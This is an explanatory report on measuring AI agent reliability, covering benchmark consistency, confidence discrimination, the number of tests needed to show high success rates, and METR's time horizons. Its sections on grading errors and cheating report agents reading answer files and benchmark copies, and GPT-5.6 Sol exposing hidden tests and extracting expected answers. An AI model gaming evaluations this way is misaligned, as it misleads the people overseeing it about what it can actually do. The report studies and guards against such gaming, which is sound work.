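The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. In the airline part of τ-bench, agents change bookings and issue refunds. Each agent ran every task five times and then rated its confidence in the result. The researchers used a separate language model to check the records of the runs for broken rules. They turned off random sampling where the provider allowed it, so they warn that agents in ordinary use may be less consistent.

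### Faults and rewordings

Researchers test robustness by deliberately introducing faults into the agent's environment. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) puts software between the agent and its tools. The software randomly replaces some of the tools' responses with error messages or altered answers. The faults include timeouts, refusals because of too many requests, incomplete data and changed formats. Only some of them go away if the agent tries again.

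Gupta rewords the tasks at two levels. Light changes swap synonyms, rewrite dates and reorder the requirements. Heavier ones also add irrelevant details or have the user correct the request partway through. The correct final state stays the same, so one check can grade every version.

Gupta tested agents with Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 tasks, with two runs in each condition. The success rate of the Gemini agents fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% with the heavier rewording, or 14 more failures in 160 runs. A simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and a more elaborate one, designed to reflect on its mistakes, recovered from 35 of 52. These samples are too small to show that the simple design is better, and both models are old.

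Rabanser and colleagues set the chance of a fault at 20% and had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each instruction. Most of the agents they tested coped well with faults. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the scores, and eight of the 15 agents score 1.00 for faults. Scores for reworded instructions range from 0.76 to 0.96. The agent with the highest success rate, 80%, scores 0.90 for rewording, so it would succeed only about 72% of the time with new wording. An agent can see from an error message that something is wrong, but it gets no such warning when it misreads a sentence.

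### The Princeton results and the trend

The 15 agents' success rates range from 16.7% to 80%, and their overall reliability scores range from 0.69 to 0.87. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were clearly more accurate than earlier ones and slightly more reliable on τ-bench. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors, according to Princeton University.

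The 80% agent scores 0.85 for outcome consistency. With five runs per task, this means between 16% and 23% of its tasks gave mixed results. Agents were better at repeating the same types of action than at repeating them in the same order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to do a task.

Safety improved, with recent models breaking fewer rules. But the harm scores of ten of the 15 agents correspond to an average violation of medium severity or slightly worse. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund.

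The overall score is a poor guide to how much more slowly reliability has grown than accuracy, because even a bad agent scores well and so can improve a great deal without gaining many points. The agent with a 16.7% success rate gets 0.69. It scores 0.80 for outcome consistency because it fails most tasks every time, and rewording an instruction does little to lower the success rate of an agent that already fails most tasks.

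The Thinkingbox results also give some reason to doubt that reliability has stalled. Claude Opus 5 solved 241 tasks in all 20 runs, compared with 70 for Claude Opus 4.6. Astra solved 231 in all 20 runs and GPT-5.4 solved 128, even though GPT-5.4 had the higher average success rate. The tracker does not yet cover Opus 5 or Astra. The improvement has not been steady, since GPT-5.6 Sol solved fewer tasks in all 20 runs than GPT-5.4 did. These figures also come from a single benchmark.

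### Handing over uncertain cases

Predictability is probably the most valuable of the four dimensions for a company deciding whether to use an agent. An agent that fails too often to do the whole job may still be good enough for part of it, if its stated confidence shows which cases to hand to a person.

To choose which cases to check, the company needs discrimination, meaning higher confidence in results that are right than in results that are wrong. Calibration alone isn't enough, because an agent that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated but gives every case the same rating. A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The agents on the tracker score between 0.54 and 0.75, and the agent with the 80% success rate, one of the best performers, scores 0.54.

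The Brier score can hide this weakness, because it rises with accuracy. The 80% agent has a Brier score of 0.81. It would have scored at least 0.84 if it had stated 80% confidence every time.

Suppose the invoice agent rates its confidence in each result before the result takes effect, and the company sorts the week's 200 disputes by that rating. The company accepts the agent's results for the highest-rated cases, and clerks redo the rest. The agent costs $3 a case, including the cases clerks redo. A case handled by a clerk costs $58 on average, including the cost of clerks' errors, and each wrong result from the agent costs $1,100.

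The table compares two agents that are each right 90% of the time, so each makes 20 errors in 200 cases. The agent with discrimination of 0.74 makes four errors in the half of the cases where it is most confident, four in the next 30% and 12 in the last 20%. The agent with discrimination of 0.87 makes one, three and 16 errors in the same groups.

| Share of cases the agent keeps | Success rate on those cases, discrimination 0.74 | Weekly cost, discrimination 0.74 | Success rate on those cases, discrimination 0.87 | Weekly cost, discrimination 0.87 |
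|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | $22,600 | 90% | $22,600 |
| 80% | 95% | $11,720 | 97.5% | $7,320 |
| 50% | 96% | $10,800 | 99% | $7,500 |

Clerks working alone cost $11,600 a week. With discrimination of 0.74, about the best on the tracker, the company saves just $800 a week, and only if the agent hands half the cases to clerks. With discrimination of 0.87, it saves more than $4,000 a week. If the confidence ratings were useless, the agent would succeed on 90% of the cases it kept after handing over 40.

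The company should let the agent keep a case when the expected loss from an error is less than the $58 a clerk would cost. That requires a chance of success above 94.7%. To find which confidence rating corresponds to that chance, the company has to compare the agent's past ratings with actual results, because the agent may not succeed on 95% of the cases it rates at 95%.

The savings also depend on how well clerks handle the cases they receive, which are likely to be harder than average. The agent with discrimination of 0.87 hands over 40 cases. If the clerks got only 90% of those right, the weekly cost would rise from $7,320 to $10,400.

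The company could also run the agent three times on a copy of its records and hand over any dispute where the answers differ. This would raise the agent's cost to $9 a case and would not catch a mistake that the agent makes every time.

### High accuracy and the other measures

Rabanser and colleagues accept that separate measures of reliability would be redundant if agents were perfectly accurate, but current agents are far from perfect accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra have nearly the same average success rate on Thinkingbox-Bench, yet the number of tasks solved in every run was more than twice as high for Astra.

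Consistency can affect pass^8 less as accuracy rises. If an agent's average success rate is 90%, its pass^8 can be as low as 43%, if every task has the same success rate, or as high as 90%, if the agent always solves nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth. At 99% the range is from 92% to 99%, and at 99.9% it is less than one percentage point wide. Once an agent is right 99% of the time or more, a company therefore learns little from measuring consistency that it doesn't already know from accuracy.

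They also argue that researchers will keep designing harder benchmarks, so agents will keep falling short of perfect scores. This matters less to a company whose invoice disputes stay about as hard as they are now. But measuring safety does not become redundant in the same way, because even at 99%, you can't tell from the success rate whether the remaining errors are clumsy replies or payments to a fraudster.

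### Errors in the grading

All these measures depend on correct grading. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Accuracy was much higher on those 26 tasks than on all 50. Among the reliability dimensions, predictability improved the most. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Safety scores also rose for almost every agent, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. A wrong answer key can make a task that the agent always solves look like one that it always fails, and both score 1 on outcome consistency.

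Other faults in a test make agents look better than they are. The Princeton team found that agents could access a file of answers to GAIA questions on the test computer. Many agents also went to websites that hosted copies of the benchmark. The team blocked access to the file and the websites before producing the latest results. On Thinkingbox-Bench, most tasks have no check on the agent's final message, so an agent can make the right change, describe it wrongly to the customer, and still pass.

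The invoice company would have the same problem if it used past decisions as its answer key. Its clerks are right 97% of the time, so about 3% of the recorded answers are wrong. An agent that was also right 97% of the time, but made different mistakes, would match the records in only about 94% of cases and would appear to miss the required 95%. Before rejecting the agent, the company should have an experienced clerk re-examine every case where the agent's answer differs from the record, and a sample of those where the two match.

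## How many tests are needed to show high reliability

No number of tests can prove that an agent is right at least 95% of the time, because a worse agent can pass by luck. But the company with the invoice disputes can limit its risk of approving an agent that falls short. If it accepts a 5% risk, a short formula gives the number of tests it needs. That number is small for a 95% success rate, but it grows about tenfold each time the allowed failure rate is cut to a tenth.

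### Tests without an error

If an agent's true success rate is R, it gets n separate cases right in a row with a chance of R^n. An agent that is right 95% of the time gets 20 in a row right in 36% of attempts, so 20 successes show little. The company needs enough cases to bring that chance down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(R)

For R = 95% the answer is 58.4, so the company needs 59 cases. If the agent gets all 59 right, 95% is its lower confidence bound, the lowest true success rate compatible with the results at 95% confidence. An agent with a true success rate below 95% would pass this test less than 5% of the time, which is different from a 95% chance that an agent that passes is good enough. A company that tests many weak agents will still approve a few.

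If an agent completes n cases without an error, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is at most about 3/n. For example, 300 correct results in a row show an error rate of about 1% or less. This shortcut is called the rule of three, and it works because ln(0.05) is very close to −3.

In the table, each test costs $28: $3 for the agent's run and $25 for a clerk to establish the right answer.

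| Success rate to show | Cases without an error | Time for that many disputes to arrive | Cost of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 2 working days | $1,700 |
| 99% | 299 | 1.5 weeks | $8,400 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 15 weeks | $84,000 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 2.9 years | $839,000 |
| 99.999% | 299,572 | 29 years | $8.4 million |

### Allowing some errors

Good agents will often fail a test that allows no errors. An agent that is right 97% of the time, like the clerks, has only a 17% chance of getting 59 cases in a row right (0.97^59), so the company would reject it in five tests out of six.

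A larger test can allow a few errors at the same 5% risk. If it allows c errors, the company needs the smallest n for which an agent exactly at the bar would make c or fewer errors no more than 5% of the time:

Σ C(n, i) × (1 − R)^i × R^(n − i) ≤ 0.05, summed from i = 0 to c

For a bar of 95%, this gives:

| Errors allowed | Cases needed | Chance that a 97% agent passes | Chance that a 99% agent passes |
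|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 17% | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 23% | 76% |
| 5 | 208 | 41% | 98% |
| 21 | 601 | 80% | over 99.9% |

The number of cases needed depends mostly on how far the agent's reliability exceeds the required level. An agent that is right 99% of the time will probably pass a test of 93 cases, but one that is right 97% of the time needs a test of about 600 to have a fair chance of passing.

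A sequential test usually needs fewer cases, because the company checks the score after every case and stops as soon as the result is clear. To tell a 97% agent from a 95% agent, the company starts the score at zero, adds 1 for each correct result and subtracts 24.5 for each error. These steps come from the ratio of the two agents' chances of producing each result. The agent passes if the score reaches 133 and fails if it falls to −66. A 97% agent passes about 80% of the time and a 95% agent about 5% of the time, as in the test of 601 cases. On average, the sequential test takes about 390 cases for the better agent and 230 for the worse one.

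The company has to decide in advance when it will stop testing. If it repeats the 59-case test with new disputes until the agent passes, an agent with a true success rate of 95% has a 39% chance of passing within ten tries.

### Error bars on small tests

Researchers often report a success rate with a margin of error. The usual formula for the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed success rate and n is the number of cases, and the 95% interval is p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. After 59 successes in 59 cases, this gives 100% plus or minus zero, which would mean that the agent never fails.

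Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of models whose true success rates they knew. With 100 questions, the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, averaged over models of every quality. The intervals are less reliable when the true rate is near 100%. For an agent that is right 97% of the time, an interval from 100 cases contains the true rate only about 80% of the time.

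Whether an agent passes can depend on the formula used. Suppose the invoice agent gets 194 of 200 disputes right. The usual formula gives a lower confidence bound just above 95%. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for small tests, gives 94.3%, and the exact method behind the tables above gives 94.2%. Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact method too cautious in general, but here both methods give a bound below 95%, so 200 cases with six errors aren't enough to show 95% reliability.

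### Repeated runs are not new cases

The formulas assume that the tests are independent, so the 59 cases have to be 59 different disputes. Repeated runs help estimate pass^k, but 59 correct runs on one dispute show only that the agent can handle that dispute.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to calculate the standard error when results come in groups:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + S/n²)

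SE is the ordinary standard error and n is the total number of results. S is a sum over every pair of different results from the same group, with each pair counted twice. Each pair contributes the product of the two results' differences from the overall average. If results within a group tend to succeed or fail together, S is positive and the standard error grows.

Suppose the company runs the agent ten times on each of 100 disputes, and it always solves 90 of them and always fails the other ten. The ordinary formula treats these as 1,000 separate results and gives a standard error of 0.95 percentage points. The clustered formula gives 3 points, the same as for 100 single runs. The 900 repeat runs add no information about how the agent would do on new disputes.

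Real agents vary more from run to run, so repeating each question helps somewhat. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly across the questions, from 0% to 100%. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking it four times cuts it by half. More repetition can't cut it by more than two thirds.

Different cases can form groups too. Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a benchmark with several questions about each passage of text, and 1.88 times on a set of maths questions translated into several languages. Invoice disputes may form groups by supplier, because an agent that misreads one supplier's layout will misread it every time. The clustered formula also needs a reasonable number of groups. Bowyer and colleagues found that it produced unreliable intervals on small tests,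 so 200 disputes from four suppliers would still be weak evidence of how well the agent handles a fifth supplier's disputes.

### The mix of cases

A test predicts future results only if its cases resemble future work. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that a program's reliability is specific to the environment in which it is used. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to convert a reliability result from one environment to another.

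The invoice agent that was right on 98% of price disputes and 78% of the others had an overall success rate of 90%. If the company chooses test cases that are easy to grade, and 90% of them are price disputes, the agent will score about 96% and appear to meet the standard. A random sample of recent disputes avoids this. The company may also want to test extra cases that are rare and expensive, such as fraud, but it should score those separately.

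### How grading errors limit the result

When the required success rate is high, errors in the answer key quickly become more common than errors by the agent. If the company grades against old decisions and 3% of them are wrong, even a perfect agent has only a 17% chance of matching the key on 59 cases in a row. If the company uses 2,995 cases to show a 99.9% success rate, a perfect agent would have a 95% chance of passing only if the key had fewer than one error in about 58,000 answers.

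Re-examining every apparent failure removes most of these false alarms, but errors that the grader misses still make the agent look better than it is. If the grader misses one error in five, 299 apparent successes in a row show 98.75% reliability instead of 99%. More tests don't fix this, because the grader will miss the same share of errors.

### Changes to the agent

Strictly, the count of successes starts again at zero whenever someone changes the model or the instructions, even to improve them. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault and can make a program worse by any amount. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a repair was to run the program for a long time afterwards without a failure.

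Companies will want to repeat only part of a test after a small change. Hsu and colleagues list two unsolved problems, which are how to decide which changes call for a complete new test and how many times to repeat a test when an agent's behaviour varies. Princeton University's *Key Findings* recommends retesting at regular intervals because performance can decline without anyone noticing.

Changing an agent often also limits how high a success rate a company can show from new work alone. If the company changed its agent monthly and tested each version only on that month's roughly 870 disputes, a month without errors would show only that the success rate was at least about 99.65%. To show a higher rate, the company would also need to test each version on stored disputes.

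Testers sometimes turn off the randomness in an agent's answers to get steadier results, but this changes the agent they are testing. Miller advises against it unless the agent will also run that way in use. In one of his examples, turning off the randomness raises the expected score on a true/false test from 67% to 75%.

### Why METR publishes no 99% time horizon

METR publishes 50% and 80% time horizons but no 99% horizon, which it says would require many more tasks, and those tasks would have to be very short. It is hard to design such tasks and to measure reliably how long people take to do them. The estimate would also depend heavily on choices of method and on any broken tasks.

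By the sample-size formula, METR would need an agent to solve 299 different tasks of about the same length, with no failures, to show 99% success at that length. Its suite has more than 100 tasks, but they range widely in length. METR runs each task six times, but this doesn't increase the number of different tasks. If a fault in the test makes one task in 100 impossible, even a perfect agent scores 99%.

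The 50% and 80% horizons have grown in much the same way, so METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend. That is a reasonable guess about the rate of growth, but a company can't use it to work out how long a task an agent can do today with 99% success.

### The argument from aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem before AI agents existed. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered aircraft software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy could expect to wait over 1.1 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still be 114 years.

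The two NASA researchers then asked whether engineers could stop testing earlier and extrapolate, since failures become rarer as programmers fix faults. In one program, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98% to under 0.1% over the first six faults. If that trend continued, programmers would have to fix 23 faults to meet the aircraft target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

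Littlewood and Strigini found a similar pattern of diminishing returns. In tests of a military-style command and control system, the average time between failures became 3.6 times as long only after total testing time had grown almost twelvefold. Programmers find the frequent faults first, so each later one takes longer to find and matters less.

Adding backups doesn't avoid the problem. Several teams can each write a version of the same program and combine the outputs by vote, but Butler and Finelli point out that testing can't confirm that the versions fail independently. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it. In an experiment they cite with 27 versions of a program, multiple versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

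Kalra and Paddock applied the same argument to self-driving cars in 2016. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, then by the rule of three, self-driving cars would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 also accepts that extremely high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate through statistical testing.

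A company can still show that an invoice agent is right 95% of the time. How much reliability anyone can show depends on the system, the available evidence and the money for testing. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny that they set one numerical limit for all systems.

Office agents can also be tested more quickly than aircraft software, because they can process cases faster than new ones arrive. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive few inputs but can process each one quickly. If software gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could show that it meets even the aircraft target. A company can likewise run many copies of an agent on stored disputes at once, but it still has to check the answers. Littlewood and Strigini observe that faster computers have made long simulated tests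 practical, and that the remaining doubts are often about the test equipment and the answer key.

### Using earlier evidence

A company usually knows something about an agent before testing it. In a Bayesian analysis, the company first states how plausible it finds each possible success rate, then updates those judgements with the test results. If it starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, it needs 58 correct results in a row to be 95% sure that the rate is at least 95%, which is almost the same number as before.

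If a company counts an earlier trial as 40 correct results, it needs only 18 more. But to show 99.9% reliability, it would still need 2,954. Earlier evidence makes a large difference at that level only if it is equivalent to thousands of correct results, and few companies have that much evidence about a new agent.

The method assumes that the earlier evidence concerns the same kind of work and an agent similar enough to the new one. People have to judge how much weight to give that evidence, and they can be badly wrong even after careful study. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, says the expensive analyses behind claims of very low accident rates are "so often wrong". Littlewood and Strigini had concluded in 1993 that combining several kinds of evidence supports stronger claims than testing alone, but not claims strong enough for the most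 critical systems.

### Looking for failures directly

The company could also test the cases where it expects trouble. Suppose 5% of disputes involve foreign currency or a partial delivery, and the agent makes errors only on these. The agent can then fail on up to 2% of them and still succeed on 99.9% of all disputes. The company can show that the agent is this reliable with 149 difficult cases in a row without an error, instead of 2,995 cases drawn from all disputes.

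The saving depends on the claim that the agent makes no errors on the other 95% of disputes. If it gets one in 500 of those wrong, its overall success rate can't exceed about 99.8%, even if it gets every difficult one right. The company also has to know how common the difficult cases are.

Testers can also search for inputs that make an agent fail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that such a search may find failures too rare to matter in use. It may also miss common failures if it doesn't cover the inputs that cause them. A search is therefore better for finding faults to fix than for estimating a success rate.

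### Extrapolating from near misses

Jones and colleagues propose a way to forecast failures that haven't happened yet. Even if a model answers a question safely once, it may still have a one-in-1,000 chance of answering it badly. The researchers estimate this chance for every question in a test, either from the probabilities the model assigns to its words or by asking the same question many times. They then take the ten highest chances and fit a line relating −log(−log p) to log n, where p is the chance of a bad answer and n is the number of questions. Extending the line gives a forecast of the highest chance of a bad answer among many more questions than they tested.

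One study used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases involving misuse, such as requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals. That is accurate enough to help decide whether a danger deserves attention, but a forecast that is off by a factor of ten could put a 1% error rate at 0.1%.

The forecast assumes that future questions come from the same mix as the test questions, and that the test is large enough to show how the highest risks grow. Jones and colleagues checked it only up to 1,000 times the number of questions they had tested. They also studied single answers, which are cheaper to repeat than an agent's work. At $3 a run, running the invoice agent 100 times on each of 100 disputes would cost $30,000. The forecast would cover occasional errors on disputes like those 100, but not errors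 on kinds of dispute missing from the sample.

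## Measuring the length of task an agent can complete

Testing an agent on disputes that take a clerk half an hour doesn't show whether it could handle one that takes two hours. Researchers study this using an agent's 50% or 80% time horizon, which METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR had noticed that agents often seemed to have the skill for each step but struggled to string many steps together, which would explain why they find longer tasks harder.

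### How METR tests an agent

METR chooses self-contained tasks with clear goals, so that a program can score the result. The suite it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). Examples include writing a function to a specification and training a program to sort data into classes.

Each task has to be one coherent piece of work. METR would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each take one. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. By this rule, the company's 200 disputes a week count as a half-hour task done 200 times, not as one 100-hour task.

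METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. According to Nguyen and Fithian, about four people typically attempt each task. METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times (the nth root of the product of n times), which gives one slow attempt less influence than the ordinary average would. If four clerks took 15, 30, 30 and 60 minutes to handle a dispute, the geometric mean would be 30 minutes and the ordinary average almost 34. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

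METR thinks its human times are probably too long for people who know the work, because its testers start each task without background. It compares a two-hour task in its suite to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. An experienced clerk settles an invoice dispute in 30 minutes, but a newcomer might need an hour. The newcomer's time is the fairer one to compare with METR's horizons.

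METR then prepares the agent by trying the model on a small set of practice tasks, choosing a scaffold that suits it and fixing failures unrelated to its ability. It runs the agent six times on each test task, with limits on time and on the amount of text the model can use. METR's staff use language models, keyword searches and their own reading to search the records for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring. Several people review the suspicious runs and correct the scores. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks. The result doesn't depend on how long the agent took, though agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

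### From test results to a horizon

METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, to the results for each agent:

p(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log2 h50 − log2 t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, p(t) is the agent's chance of success, h50 is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR uses the values of h50 and β that best fit the recorded successes and failures. Many of the tasks are variations on one another, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family.

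When t equals h50, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. Each time the task gets half as long, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) grow by a factor of e^β. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is:

h80 = h50 / 2^(ln 4 / β)

METR measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These values imply a β of about 0.41, so halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by 1.5. On this curve, Opus 4.5 would succeed on 79% of tasks that take a person 30 minutes, 71% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks.

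Because the slope is gentle, small changes in success rate can shift the 50% horizon a lot. Suppose better tools raised the odds of success by half on every task. The agent would succeed on 60% of tasks at the old horizon instead of 50%, and its horizon would double to more than nine and a half hours. Its success rate on half-hour tasks would rise only from 79% to 85%, so a company that looked only at the doubled horizon would overestimate the improvement.

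### Horizons from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6 Astra

The longest 50% horizons have grown from seconds to days in about four years. The values in the table up to Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Year of release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 hours |
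| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week |

The later values are much less certain than the earlier ones. To fit the curve on both sides of the 50% point, METR needs some tasks that an agent can do and some that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and METR's 95% confidence interval for it was 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes David Rein of METR as writing, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its suite could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

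Values also change when METR changes its methods. Its first estimate for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with the 3 hours in Lee's list. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the confidence intervals for recent models. In March it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had made some recent horizons up to 20% too long. Anyone comparing two agents should therefore take both values from the same version.

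METR published a larger revision on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's tests of public models on a suite that includes much longer tasks than the previous one, whose longest tasks took about 30 hours. Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If the working-week figure is a 50% horizon like the others, Astra would still fail half of the week-long tasks.

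### Tasks that need judgement

A program can check whether code runs, but not whether a research idea is worth pursuing. This difference affects both how developers train models and how METR tests them. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to good results. This method works best when a computer can check the results quickly.

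METR has therefore started using tasks without an automatic check. In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks before its release. One was a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly, and another used a collection of conceptual arguments that people had rated.

The November revision included similar work. In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, says METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

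The models are improving at this work too. According to Newsroom America, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on test design, where it had rated models "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. By Faisal's account, however, no model clears the bar on work that depends heavily on judgement. METR can't easily turn such ratings into a time horizon, and Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on these tasks to remain hard to establish.

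A clerk can check the answer to most invoice disputes against the order and the delivery record. But a clerk may also have to decide whether to make an exception for a supplier in difficulty, or how firmly to answer one that keeps making the same claim. A long horizon on software tasks is weak evidence that an agent would make those decisions well.

### How cheating changes the horizon

An agent can pass a test without doing the task. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids, and it found both when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to score it. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public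 model it had tested with the same simple scaffold.

METR can count a cheating run as a failure, leave it out, or count it as a success, and the horizon gets longer in that order. The reported values for GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3, 71 and more than 270 hours. The two higher values are far beyond the longest task in the suite, so they depend on extending the curve to lengths nobody tested.

The gap looks less strange given how gently these curves slope. With Opus 4.5's β of 0.41, raising success on 11-hour tasks from 50% to about 75% moves the horizon from 11.3 hours to 71. Re-scoring a quarter of the runs on the longest tasks could produce a change of that size.

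Treating every cheating run as a failure is the safest choice for a company that wants to know what an agent can do honestly, but it can be too strict, because an agent that took a shortcut might have solved the task properly if the shortcut had not been there. METR also thinks the wording of the prompts affects how often a model cheats. Reviewers may miss some cheating, in which case even the lowest value is too high.

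The same thing could happen in the invoice company's test. If the agent can search the live accounts, it may find the payment that settled an old dispute and copy the amount. It would then score well on the test but might do worse on new disputes, which have no payment to copy yet.

### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

A time horizon is meaningful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents. METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, checked this assumption with METR's results for 26 models. They estimated how difficult each task was for the models and drew a flexible curve of difficulty against human time. They required only that the curve never fall and that it have the same shape for every model.

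Difficulty for the models rose steadily with task length over most of the range, but it hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes was only slightly harder for the models than one that takes 3 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as a tenfold gain.

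To test whether the flexible curve was better, the statisticians divided the 79 families of tasks into five groups. They fitted the curve to four, predicted the results for the fifth, and repeated this for each group. Its predictions were more accurate than those of a version of METR's method on all 12 measures they used. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of their new horizons fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. The best models of 2026 have horizons well past 15 minutes, so the correction matters less for them.

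It matters more for a company with short tasks. If disputes behave like METR's software tasks, the company would gain little by giving the agent the ten-minute disputes and keeping the 25-minute ones for its clerks. Sorting the disputes by kind, as in the earlier example of price disputes, would probably work better.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that all of a model's runs on a task have the same result more often than METR's formula implies. If the formula gave the right chance of success for each task, this would happen about 60% of the time, but it happened 83% of the time. For example, in METR's results, GPT-5 solved some tasks on every run and others on none.

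METR had also tried other curves. Nguyen and Fithian report that Barry, in a 2026 METR research note, gave all the models the same slope β and got better predictions than with a separate β for each. Flexible curves fitted separately to each model did not improve on this. If β is the same for every model, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon. The Decoder had remarked that the 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 did not exceed that of older models, even though its 50% horizon set a record. Estimating the slope for Opus 4.5 separately may have partly caused that contrast.

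Despite these faults, METR's chart seems to rank models well. Nguyen and Fithian plotted their estimates of each model's ability without converting them into human time, and after they adjusted only the scale, the points were almost identical to METR's. The use of human time as the unit is more doubtful. They also see no reason to assume that the relation between time and difficulty will stay the same for much longer tasks.

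The human times are uncertain, since they often come from a handful of people or from one expert's judgement. If all of METR's human times are twice as long as they should be, every horizon is also twice as long as it should be, but the rate of growth is still correct. That kind of error is less of a problem for a forecaster than for a company that needs to know whether an agent can handle a two-hour case.

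Random errors in the times make the fitted curve flatter than it should be. If METR overestimates some tasks and underestimates others, easy and hard tasks get mixed together at every length. A flatter curve puts the 80% horizon further below the 50% horizon.

### Witkin's case against the measure

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers. His main objections are that the tasks are too unlike real work and that METR timed too few people, who were too similar to its own staff.

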